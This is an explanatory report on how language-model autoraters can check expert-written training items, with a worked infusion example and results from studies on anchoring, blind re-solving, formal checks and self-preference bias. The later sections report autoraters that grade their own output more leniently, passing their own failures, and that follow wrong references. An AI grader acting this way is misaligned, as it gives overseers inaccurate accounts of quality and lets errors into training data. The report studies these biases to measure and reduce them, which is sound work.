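Warning an autorater about earlier verdicts helps only partly. Brown and colleagues told Sonnet 4.6 that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. With this warning, the note overturned 5% of the autorater's correct verdicts instead of 18%, but it also corrected only 12% of the wrong ones instead of 30%. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) told autoraters that a text was a revision and gave them a randomly chosen low score from a supposed earlier round. Seven of eight models lowered their scores, Claude 4.5 Sonnet by 0.7 points on a scale from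 0 to 5. Neither a warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the overall shift in scores. On a company's classification data, earlier labels blocked 48% of error corrections and pushed about 10% of correct judgements towards a wrong label. Leaving the earlier verdict out of the prompt is safer than asking the model to ignore it.

### Solving the problem blind

The same reasoning supports withholding the expert's answer and solution until the autorater has solved the problem itself. It or another model then compares the two answers. For the infusion problem, a competent model would get 23 hours, find that the pharmacologist wrote 10, and flag the item. Ye and colleagues recomputed the MedCalc-Bench answers this way.

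The claimed answer must stay hidden until the autorater has given its own. The "blind re-derive" prompt in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) hides the original derivation to keep the model from anchoring on it, but still shows the claimed final answer. A model that might otherwise answer either 10 or 23 hours could therefore choose 10 because the prompt gives it as the claimed answer.

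Even when the model solves the problem without seeing any of the expert's work, comparing final answers doesn't check the expert's worked solution. If the pharmacologist had made two mistakes that cancelled out, the answers would match and the item would pass. A mismatch also doesn't show whether the model or the expert is wrong. On very hard items the model's errors produce false flags, and an ambiguous question can produce one if the model and the expert read it differently.

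A model can also make the same mistake as the person or model it is checking. When Jin and colleagues hid the original wrong answers and had the models solve the problems again, 79% of the new answers repeated or were compatible with the earlier error. But each model was re-solving a problem it had already got wrong. A model has no particular reason to repeat an expert's typing error. It is probably more likely to share a common misconception or rely on the same outdated guideline, which it may have learned from the same sources as the expert.

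Jin and colleagues got somewhat better results by asking the model a narrower question. They found the smallest visible difference between the two answers and asked the model to look for it in the image, without telling it what the answers were. For the infusion problem, the equivalent question would be what share of its final level the drug has reached after 10 hours. The result, 63%, rules out the pharmacologist's answer. On the medical images, this method caught 24% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but it also overturned 12% of the correct ones. In a dataset where only 9% of answers are wrong, it would overturn about five correct answers for every error it caught.

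### Checking the worked solution step by step

An autorater can instead look through the solution for the first step that doesn't follow. This can find bad reasoning behind a correct answer, and shows the editor where to look. *Decentralized LLM Workflows* has a prompt for this too, which instructs the model to stop and report at the first incorrect step it finds.

In the infusion problem, lines 1 to 3 pass. Line 4 passes if the autorater reads it alone and fails only if the autorater connects it with the e in line 3. Step-by-step checking also tends to miss omissions, such as a condition that was left out. If every step is valid but the solution answers a slightly different question, there is no bad step to find.

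*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that language models struggled to find the first wrong step in students' solutions to math word problems, even when they had a correct solution for comparison.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) made the task easier by separating the search for errors from the decision about whether they matter. The system splits a solution into smaller and smaller parts. A model lists possible errors in the whole solution and in each part, always with the full text in view. A model then judges several times whether each possible error is imaginary, minor or substantial. The system rejects the solution if the model calls any single error substantial often enough.

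For the infusion problem, the search might produce three complaints: line 1 doesn't name its formula, the question omits the patient's weight, and line 4 uses the wrong logarithm. The model should then call the unnamed formula a minor problem, dismiss the complaint about weight because the calculation doesn't need it, and confirm that the wrong logarithm is a substantial error.

Nie and colleagues compared this with asking the same model, gpt-oss-120b, for a direct verdict 16 times and counting the votes. They allowed each method to reject at most 5% of valid solutions. On research-level mathematics, the share of flawed solutions caught rose from 36% with voting to 58%, and on problems from the Putnam competition it rose from 38% to 70%. They chose the cut-offs on the same problems they used for testing, so the rates on new material may be lower. With stronger models, the system found nontrivial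 mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints they examined. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, but the papers' main conclusions held after the errors were corrected. The system also found errors in papers published in leading journals.

### Searching the literature

An autorater with a search tool can look for published evidence against the answer, as FutureHouse's agent did with Humanity's Last Exam. For the infusion problem, it might find the textbook rule that a drug takes about 3.3 half-lives to reach 90% of its final level. The half-life here is 0.693 ÷ 0.1, or 6.9 hours, so the rule also gives 23 hours.

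Searching is most useful for facts that can't be worked out from the question. If the pharmacologist had named a real drug and given the wrong clearance for it, an autorater solving the problem blind would use the wrong figure and confirm the answer. A search could find the correct clearance. But a newly written problem with invented numbers has no published answer, so the autorater still has to find a suitable rule and apply it correctly.

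If an autorater searches for evidence against an answer and finds none, that is only weak support for the answer, because searches miss a lot. Balepur and colleagues used web searches to check whether benchmark questions already appeared online, which is simpler than finding evidence against a claim. With Google's search service and GPT-5, 86% of the flags were correct, but the published scores imply that the system caught only about 56% of the questions that were online. The search service returned only part of what the human annotators could find by searching themselves.

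A search can also produce false alarms. A paper on children may seem to contradict an answer about adults, and an old guideline may seem to contradict a new one. Sometimes the published source is wrong. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, found misprints in the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a standard reference from NIST, the US standards institute. The two sides of one formula should have been equal, but at a test point they came to 1.598 and 0.397. The library's committee confirmed the errors.

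### Recomputing with code

Using code largely removes the risk that the autorater will make an arithmetic error. A short program can calculate the concentration minute by minute and report when it passes 90% of the final level. The result would be about 23 hours, regardless of how fluent the pharmacologist's explanation was.

*Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) argues that many intermediate claims in mathematics, science and engineering can be tested numerically, with algebra software or by fixed rules, without running another language model. In the infusion problem, such a test would confirm that 30 ÷ 5 = 6 and 5 ÷ 50 = 0.1. Line 4 would pass if "log" were treated as the common logarithm, which makes log 10 equal to 1, but fail if it were treated as the natural logarithm, which makes it about 2.3.

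The program can only run the calculation the model wrote. It won't detect a wrong clearance figure, and if the model confuses milligrams with micrograms, the program will return a precise but wrong result, and the autorater will flag a correct answer as wrong. Code is also of little use when the mistake lies in the choice of method, for instance if the drug doesn't follow this simple pattern of removal.

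### Turning the claim into something a program can test

An autorater can translate an expert's claim into a form that a program could disprove, instead of recalculating the answer itself. For example, if a pharmacologist claims that the concentration after 10 hours is 90% of 6 milligrams per litre, or 5.4, and the program calculates 3.8, the claim fails. The autorater only has to translate the claim, and the main risk is that it does so incorrectly.

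This approach has gone furthest in mathematics, where researchers write statements and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. But the program only confirms that the proof establishes the statement as written in Lean. If the translation into Lean changed a sign or left out a condition, the proof may be valid even though the statement isn't what the mathematician meant.

Mei and Douglas combine several checks on such translations. In the *semantic check*, one language model compares the Lean statement directly with the original. Separately, another model translates the Lean statement back into plain English without seeing the programmers' comments, and a third compares this version with the original. The *numerical check* evaluates the statement at sample points. The *vacuity check* looks for statements that are true only because they are empty. One of its tests replaces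 the conclusion with an arbitrary one. If the proof still works, the assumptions probably contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction.

The vacuity check caught an error that every other method had missed. The original text lists certain solutions of an equation in order of their distance from zero. The Lean version assumed that their real parts also increased in that order, which is impossible. The proof was valid, but any other conclusion could have been proved from the same assumption.

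The researchers compared the combined checks with a single verdict from GPT-5.5 on three datasets. The *accepted-error rate* is the share of accepted items that the dataset labels incorrect:

| Dataset | Items | Accepted-error rate, combined | Accepted-error rate, GPT-5.5 | False-flag rate, combined | False-flag rate, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical functions (FLMF) | 471 | 4.8% | 15.7% | 45% | 18% |
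| Beyond Compilation | 351 | 1.9% | 4.4% | 38% | 11% |
| ProofNet | 367 | 9.2% | 14.8% | 15% | 8% |

The combined checks let through fewer errors but wrongly flagged many more correct items. Between 30% and 61% of the items in these datasets were labelled incorrect. The proportion is probably far lower in ordinary expert data, so both the share of accepted items that are wrong and the share of flagged items that are wrong (precision) would be lower there.

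Some of the apparent false flags were correct. Beyond Compilation based its labels on scores from another model, GPT-5.2. When experts reviewed the flagged items that were labelled correct, they found real defects in 61 and judged 35 to be false alarms. If all the unflagged items labelled correct were sound, the false-flag rate was about 19%, half the figure in the table. The combined checks accepted only three items labelled incorrect, and the experts would have labelled two of those correct.

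The numerical check was the most reliable part. It flagged 41 items in Beyond Compilation that were labelled correct, and all 41 had real defects. About half of the semantic check's flags on such items were false alarms. But on RLM25, a set of statements from research projects, four of the numerical check's 12 flags were false alarms, because the researchers had linked some Lean definitions to the wrong calculations.

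Many of the defects reported in Beyond Compilation were in the original mathematics, and the Lean version reproduced them. One item claimed that an expression involving a function *f* and a number *z* is never larger than some constant times |*z*|². The numerical check tried *f*(*z*) = e^*z*, for which the expression equals |*z*|. When *z* is 0.001, the constant would have to be at least 1,000, and this minimum grows without limit as *z* approaches zero, so no constant works. All the language-model judges had accepted the item. In expert data, this kind of error matters most, because the expert's own claim may be false.

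Passing the numerical check doesn't prove a statement true. The sample points may miss a single exception, and the check often misses cases where a translation covers less than the original. It also can't handle most definitions, limits or infinite sums. The check cost about 20 cents and took 77 seconds per item, compared with 4 cents and 14 seconds for a GPT-5.5 verdict, but this is still very little compared with a specialist's time. The larger obstacle is that much expert work can't be turned into this kind of test. A program can check the filing deadline in a legal memo or the dose in a treatment plan, but not whether the argument is persuasive or the treatment is wise.

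## When the autorater cannot solve the problem itself

Most ways of checking an expert's answer work only if the autorater can solve the problem, or at least recognise a correct solution. This leads to a pessimistic argument:

1. Without a trusted reference answer, an autorater judges correctness well mainly on problems that it can solve.
2. The most valuable expert data are problems that models cannot yet solve.
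3. A trusted reference answer would help, but none exists, because the expert's answer is exactly what the autorater has to check.

If all three are true, autoraters are least reliable on the data where checking matters most.

Solving the problem blind shows how this happens. Suppose an autorater solves a share *s* of the sound items this way and never makes the same mistake as the expert. It then flags every wrong item, plus every sound item that it fails to solve. If *w* is the base rate:

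precision = w ÷ (w + (1 − w) × (1 − s))

With a base rate of 9%, 1,000 items give these results:

| Sound items the autorater solves | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90 | 46 | 66% |
| 80% | 90 | 182 | 33% |
| 50% | 90 | 455 | 17% |
| 0% | 90 | 910 | 9% |

An autorater that solves nothing flags everything, which tells the reviewers nothing.

The same formula gave the share of wrong answers left after Humanity's Last Exam filtered out questions that models could answer. It applies there because such a filter keeps exactly the questions on which the model and the expert disagree. If a customer buys only questions that stump a certain model, and the supplier checks them by having that model solve them again, the check will flag nearly all of them.

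### "No Free Labels"

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested whether autoraters need to be able to answer a question to grade it. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. One was about how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. The team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older chatbot benchmark whose reference answers came from GPT-4, and had to correct 15 of those 40 answers.

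Six models answered all 200 questions, and experts marked each of the 1,200 responses three times. They counted a response as wrong if any part was wrong. The researchers left out the 14% of responses on which the experts reached no clear verdict.

Five of the models then acted as autoraters. They graded with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, with a human expert's answer, or with an expert's answer that people had edited to make it wrong. Since the experts had also marked the autoraters' own answers, the researchers could separate the questions each autorater had answered correctly from those it had not. These are GPT-4o's kappas with the experts:

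| Reference | Choosing between two responses: questions it got right | Choosing between two: questions it got wrong | Grading one response: questions it got right | Grading one: questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

The biggest drop in kappa, from 0.86 on questions GPT-4o answered correctly to 0.16 on questions it got wrong, came when it chose between a correct and an incorrect response using its own answer as the reference. With an expert's answer as the reference, its kappa on the questions it got wrong was 0.83, so a lack of knowledge explains the drop better than those questions being harder to grade.

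Checking an expert's item is more like grading a single response than choosing between two, because there is usually no second answer. GPT-4o was much less reliable at grading single responses. Without a reference, its kappa was only 0.46 even on questions it could answer. The other four autoraters also did worse on questions they had got wrong.

These models are from 2024. GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, and a current model would probably answer more, so the kappas are weak evidence of how today's autoraters would perform on the same questions. But they show how an autorater is likely to perform when questions reach the limit of its ability.

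### Using the expert's answer as the reference

One could give the autorater the expert's answer as the reference. This is reasonable when grading a model, but it makes the autorater less reliable if the expert is wrong. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five autoraters tested by Krumdick and colleagues had an overall kappa of 0.69 with experts' references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the edited, wrong ones. Even when the autoraters had answered the question correctly themselves, their kappa fell from 0.56 without a reference to 0.22 with a wrong one.

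A reference taken from a different question did no such damage, with an overall kappa of 0.50. The harmful references looked right and kept the style of the originals, but they contained a false statement or a bad step that changed the final answer, like the one wrong logarithm in the pharmacologist's solution.

Newer models have the same weakness. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on marking answers to 1,151 physics questions from school exams and university textbooks. The average of the five models' marks differed from the human mark by 13% of the available marks when they were given no solution, 8% when given the correct one and 32% when given a false one. The false solutions contained errors such as a flipped sign or a number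 ten times too large. Models at this level should spot many such errors in school physics, but the prompt told them to mark strictly against the supplied solution and return only a number, so they were partly following instructions.

Later models may follow a wrong reference more faithfully than earlier ones. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked autoraters to grade strictly by the reference. On one set of science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% because it often relied on its own knowledge instead. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

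GPT-5's behaviour is better for grading a model's output, as long as the references are correct. But if a wrong expert answer gets into the training data as a reference, GPT-5 will probably grade by it, while GPT-4o might not have. Any check on the expert's answer therefore has to come before anyone uses that answer as a reference.

### Easy mathematics and difficult law

An autorater can look very accurate on questions that are easy for it. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that leading models answer almost perfectly. They gave o1 each question, its official answer and several models' responses, and asked whether the question was valid. They report a precision of 98%.

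This is much weaker evidence about expert data than it seems. Human reviewers found about 30 of the 100 questions invalid, but roughly 28 of those had a fault in the automatic grading. For example, the grading program rejected "$7.00" because the official answer was "$7". Only about one question had a wrong official answer, and one was ambiguous. The test therefore shows that o1 could recognise two ways of writing the same number, but gives almost no evidence about whether it could catch an expert's mistake.

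The 98% is also hard to reconcile with the counts. If o1 had flagged all 30 invalid questions, its precision would have been 100% with no false flags and 97% with one. The figure may instead be the share of all 100 verdicts that were correct.

A Polish study went to the other extreme. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, had three models take the qualifying examination for the National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model had to draft a legal judgment. The official examining committee marked the drafts, and so did GPT-4o, using criteria drawn from the committee's own documents:

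| Author of the judgment | Committee's mark out of 100 | GPT-4o's mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a Polish model) | 8 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50. The widest gap was on the use of legal provisions, where the committee gave all three drafts 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave each of them 28. The drafts misapplied some laws and cited others that don't exist. They were also well written, and at first they seemed legally sound even to the committee.

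GPT-4o had the correct legal analysis while marking, so a good reference isn't always enough. The autorater also has to judge whether a long argument applies the law properly, which may take much the same skill as writing the argument.

The study covers only three drafts and one 2024 autorater, so it can't show how common such failures are. The committee's reported comments are also not entirely consistent, since it criticised Claude's draft for naming one adjudicator instead of three, and GPT-4.1's for naming several when the case required only one.

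References work better when the question has a definite official answer. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an autorater compared GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes with the official answers, and agreed with human raters 88% of the time. It accepted 3% of the wrong answers but rejected 15% of the correct ones, some because they left out detail. Two of the researchers could do the human rating without specialist legal training, since they mainly had to compare two texts.

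Newer models may also detect legal flaws that GPT-4o would have missed, but they can still differ from a human examiner on how much a flaw should lower the mark. In an example from *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners gave the same Thai bar-exam answer 1, 7 and 8 points, while Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4 Pro both gave it 5.5. The main reason for the mark of 1 was that the answer did not cite the decisive section of the law. Both models pointed out the same omission but treated it as less serious.

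### Is checking easier than solving?

An autorater can sometimes check an answer to a problem it couldn't solve itself. Finding the prime factors of a large number takes a long time, but multiplying them together to check them takes only a moment. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares this with human memory, in which recognising something is easier than recalling it. An autorater that couldn't solve the infusion problem might still be able to check the answer of 10 hours by putting it into the formula.

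*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu et al., 2025) looked for the same effect in olympiad mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent competition problems, and mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in these solutions as correct or incorrect. When the three models checked their own solutions, they almost always judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly.

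That comparison is an easy test to pass. A model that gets 60% of its steps right and approves all of them has also judged 60% correctly. It beats its own solving rate if it flags more wrong steps than correct ones.

GPT-5's results across all the solutions are more convincing. Pandit and colleagues measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of correct work accepted and the share of incorrect work rejected. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-5 scored 87% on individual steps and 90% on whole solutions. If 9% of items were wrong, and an autorater caught 90% of those and flagged 10% of the sound ones, about 47% of the items it flagged would be wrong.

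Weaker models approved nearly every step. GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy on steps was only 56%. The models ranked roughly in order of their ability to solve very hard mathematics problems, which suggests that an autorater needs a certain level of skill even if it can't write the whole solution.

*Variation in Verification* reports results for 14 open models and GPT-4o. On problems of medium difficulty, the models that solved more also checked better. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65% as solving ability increased.

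Problem difficulty mostly affected whether autoraters accepted correct answers. They tended to write their own solution, get it wrong and reject the right answer; on the hard problems, 39% of these false rejections involved such a mistake. Whether autoraters caught wrong answers depended more on which model had written them. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from a small Llama model but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models often contradicted themselves in their answers, while stronger ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

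An expert's errors are probably more like the stronger model's. The pharmacologist's solution, for example, is orderly and has a single bad step. On hard expert items, autoraters may therefore both reject sound answers because the problem is hard and miss errors because the surrounding reasoning is good.

Facts may be harder to check than reasoning. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that problems in logic and mathematics were easier to verify than those that depended on recalling facts. *The Future of Facts* cites a study in which Qwen-2 was no better at checking answers to factual questions than at producing them. This is probably because a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't work it out.

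Search can supply missing facts, and code can sometimes refute a claim that the autorater couldn't have assessed alone, as Mei and Douglas's numerical check did. So what matters is what an autorater can do with its tools, which may be considerably more than it can do without them. Another possible remedy is to have models debate an answer.

### Are the most valuable items out of reach?

Labs may not want problems that a model never solves, because reinforcement learning then has nothing to reward. If a model solves a problem occasionally, its answers can also provide some evidence about whether the expert's answer is correct.

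Suppose an autorater solves a type of problem in one of eight attempts. If it tries each problem once, it will wrongly flag about 88% of the sound items. If it tries each problem 64 times and flags an item only when none of its answers matches the expert's, the chance of a false flag is (7/8)^64, or about 0.02%, as long as the attempts are independent.

However, the autorater may also reproduce the expert's mistake. If it takes the wrong logarithm in one attempt out of 50, there is a 73% chance that it will do so at least once in 64 attempts, and the faulty item will then pass. With more attempts, the autorater wrongly rejects fewer correct answers but also lets through more errors of the kind a model might make. These errors do the most damage in training, as the earlier example of reinforcement learning showed.

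Truong and colleagues use occasional successes differently, by comparing the results of 40 to 91 models on each benchmark. A question looks suspicious if models that do well on the other questions tend to get it wrong. Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks and found real flaws in up to 84% of them. This method doesn't depend on a single autorater, but it can't assess a question if no model ever matches the reference answer.

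The autorater may also be stronger than the model in training. A company training a small model can check its data with the best model on the market, which may solve the problems easily. Frontier labs have the most difficulty, because no stronger model exists to check the data for their best model. They are also likely to be the main buyers of the hardest questions.

Models keep improving, so problems that are too hard for an autorater today may not be for long. Pandit and colleagues note that AI systems had already reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. GPT-5.2 correctly answered 52% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions that Zhai and colleagues had revised, and the strongest models of late 2026 are considerably better. An autorater built on one of them can check a lot of material that GPT-4o could not.

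But this doesn't solve the problem if customers keep asking for questions that defeat the newest models. Specialists will then write harder questions, and the autorater will again be working close to its limit. A supplier could recheck older data whenever a better model comes out to find errors that earlier autoraters missed, although some of the faulty items would already have gone into training.

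### What experts add once a model can solve the problem

If an autorater can reliably solve a question with a definite answer, the developer often shouldn't pay a specialist to write that answer. Krumdick and colleagues found that GPT-4o's own answers, once experts had verified them, worked nearly as well as human-written references, with a kappa of 0.61 compared with 0.69. The specialist could check a model's answer instead, which is probably quicker than writing one.

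An expert's answer is more useful when the model solves the problem only some of the time. A model that gets 23 hours in one attempt out of eight has produced the right answer but may be unable to pick it out. The expert's answer identifies it, and training can then make the model produce it more often.

Much expert work has no single correct answer. A rubric for a legal judgment records what a practising lawyer considers essential, such as whether omitting a particular provision is a minor fault or a fatal one. The Thai examiners disagreed about this, so a model can't settle it just by being good at law. Specialists also know which problems come up in practice, and a model that can solve any problem it is given may still be poor at choosing the ones worth training on.

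An expert's answer is also useful as independent evidence. If a pharmacologist and a model separately arrive at 23 hours, the answer is more trustworthy than if either had produced it alone. If the developer uses only models, a mistake the models all learned from the same source, such as an outdated rule for converting methadone doses, could enter the training data without any answer contradicting it.

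## Self-preference: what it is, how it is measured and what causes it

*Self-preference* is an autorater's tendency to grade its own output higher than equally good work by others. *Family preference* is the same tendency towards the output of related models, such as a smaller model from the same developer.

An autorater that scores every answer leniently shows neither bias, because it raises all scores alike. An autorater also isn't biased if it prefers its own answer because that answer is better, as when a strong model picks its own correct solution over a weaker model's wrong one.

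Self-preference might seem irrelevant to expert data, since the autorater didn't write the items. But model-written text gets in anyway. Some specialists use chatbots against the rules, and language models drafted the rubrics for *Xpertbench* and some of the repairs to Humanity's Last Exam. An autorater that solves a problem blind also produces an answer of its own, which it may then have to compare with the expert's. (A general preference for model-written text over expert writing is a separate bias.)

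### Counting wrongful passes

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, look only at criteria that an answer fails. They count how often the autorater marks such a criterion as met, which is a wrongful pass, and then compare its own answers with those of unrelated models:

self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that the autorater passes ÷ average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

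If an autorater passes 12% of its own failures and 8% of unrelated models' failures, the ratio is 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5. An autorater that passes 40% of its own failures and 40% of other models' failures is lenient, but its ratio is 1. Writing better answers doesn't directly raise the ratio, because only criteria that an answer fails are counted. For family preference, the numerator is the share of failures that the autorater passes for other models in its family.

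Twelve models each answered the questions and graded all the answers, on three benchmarks. IFEval tests simple instructions, such as using no commas, that a program can check. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and the autorater had to say whether the code would pass each of 5,685 tests. HealthBench consists of medical conversations with criteria written by people. These are the ratios for six of the models:

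| Autorater | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically significant. GPT-5 failed only 32 instructions and, when judging its own answers, marked 7 of those as passed, so its true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.5. The evidence from LiveCodeBench is much stronger, and it shows that a completely objective criterion doesn't prevent self-preference.

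On HealthBench, the Llama models graded their own answers more harsly than other models' answers, but GPT-5 gave itself more than 4 extra points out of 100, after adjustment for its general strictness. A difference of that size could change the order of the top models in a ranking. The effect was stronger in conversations about emergency referrals, and slightly stronger for criteria that describe a fault rather than a merit.

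No program can decide whether a medical answer meets a HealthBench criterion, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five models from different developers as the correct verdict. One of the five, GPT-oss-120B, is from the same model family as GPT-5. Leaving it out raised GPT-5's ratio from 1.54 to 1.67, so the published figure is probably a little low.

### How an autorater can be 97% accurate and have a ratio of 20

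GPT-5's verdicts on LiveCodeBench were 97% accurate, but it passed 128 of its own 337 failures (38%). That is 20 times the average rate of 1.9% for unrelated models.

Both figures are possible because GPT-5 rarely failed. It graded 12 models' answers on 5,685 tests, giving about 68,000 verdicts, and only 337 of them (0.5%) were on its own failures. Even passing all 337 would have lowered its accuracy by just half a percentage point. The same problem could go unnoticed in expert data. If only a few items in a batch contain text from the autorater's own model family, a high overall catch rate is weak evidence of a high catch rate on those items.

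The ratio can also mislead if it appears alone. These are the shares behind some of the LiveCodeBench ratios:

| Autorater | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38% | 1.9% | 36 | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 20% | 3.3% | 17 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 17% | 13 | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78% | 58% | 20 | 1.3 |
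| Llama 4 Scout | 79% | 68% | 11 | 1.2 |

A buyer needs to know what share of its own faulty code a model passes and what share of unrelated models' faulty code it passes, as well as the ratio of the two. Llama 4 Scout has a much lower ratio than GPT-5, but it passes most of the faulty code it checks, whichever model wrote it. GPT-5 passes a smaller share, even of its own faulty code. Scout's ratio could not have been much higher, because it passes 68% of unrelated models' failures, and passing all of its own would give a ratio of only 1.5.

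### Bias or weak judging?

Other studies measure self-preference by asking an autorater to choose between its own answer and another model's. The simplest measure is how often it picks its own, but this rate also rises when its answers are better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) corrects for quality with a *gold judgment*, the majority choice of three other models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). The score is the share of comparisons in which the autorater prefers its own answer, minus the share in which the gold judgment favors that answer.

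For example, Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers when it compared them with those of Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen preferred its own answers 52.3% of the time, but the gold judges preferred them 54.5% of the time, which gives Qwen a score of −2.2 points. Llama preferred Qwen's answers only 50.0% of the time, so a comparison with Llama's judgments alone would have made Qwen seem to favour itself.

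The gold judgments are open to doubt. In 100 comparisons between a large and a small Llama model, people preferred the large model's answer 63 times and the gold judges chose it 66 times, but people and judges made the same choice in only 74 comparisons.

A bigger problem is that a biased autorater and an incompetent one can get the same score. Suppose the gold judges prefer a weak model's answers only 10% of the time. If the weak model judges at random, it will pick its own answers 50% of the time and score 40 points without favouring itself. Chen and colleagues found a score of 41.7 points for the smallest model in the Qwen2.5 series and only 2.1 for a model 28 times its size. They concluded that larger models are less biased, but larger models are also better judges, which could explain the difference.

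Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took cases in which the autorater's own answer was worse than a competing one, and measured the probability that it would choose its own answer anyway. Then they replaced that answer with another model's, which was also worse than the competing one, and measured again. Any self-preference should show up as the difference between the two probabilities:

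| Autorater | Task | Chooses its own worse answer | Chooses another model's worse answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | General instructions | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Multiple-choice knowledge | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Multiple-choice knowledge | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Multiple-choice knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
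| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

The first row is the same small Qwen model that had scored 41.7 points. It was in effect tossing a coin.

Across 37,448 comparisons that reproduced four earlier studies, weak judging accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, leaving 10.4% unexplained. These are shares of the total effect, not of models. About half of the earlier results remained statistically significant.

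The remaining difference was concentrated in certain models and tasks. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, it rose steadily with model size in the Qwen2.5 series, from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 19.3 for the 72B model. Chen and colleagues found the opposite, probably because small models choose almost at random on questions they can't answer, and earlier measures counted this as bias. However, the 72B model got few questions wrong, so its result is based on only 50 questions.

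Shared wrong beliefs don't seem to explain all of the remaining self-preference. A model that wrongly believes the answer is B might prefer any response that says B, whoever wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by using only replacements with the same wrong answer as the autorater's, and got similar results with wider margins of error.

Pombal and colleagues faced a similar objection, that a strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot. Some evidence supports this, as GPT-oss-120B passed 20% of its own failures on LiveCodeBench but about 30% of GPT-5's. When they compared GPT-5's failures only with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model of roughly similar ability, GPT-5's ratio fell from 20 to about 6. On the 209 tests that both models had failed, it was 5.5. A large part of the original ratio therefore comes from including weaker models with more obvious errors, but the remaining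 difference is still large.

### Some models favour others

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed little bias either way. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, first scored the models' answers to 100 questions. Each model then compared its own answers with other models' answers that had almost the same score, in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both orders in 74% of pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 19%. When neither answer was their own, both models chose any given answer in both orders about 43% of the time.

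This baseline corrects for models whose choice changes with the order of the answers, but not for a general preference for certain kinds of answers. An autorater that prefers long answers and also writes them will choose its own more often, even if it would treat long answers from other sources the same way. The method also depends on the two scoring models correctly judging the answers to be equally good.

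*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) found a similar split among newer models. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon graded the writing quality of 90 texts by models from the same three developers. Popov estimated how strict each grader was and how well each developer's models wrote, using only the scores that graders gave to other developers' texts. On a scale from 0 to 10, Gemini scored its own family's texts 0.55 points higher than these estimates predicted and GPT scored its own 0.34 points higher, while Claude scored its own 0.28 points lower. The biases were fairly small but consistent, and Gemini's appeared on all 30 writing topics.

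### Recognition and familiarity

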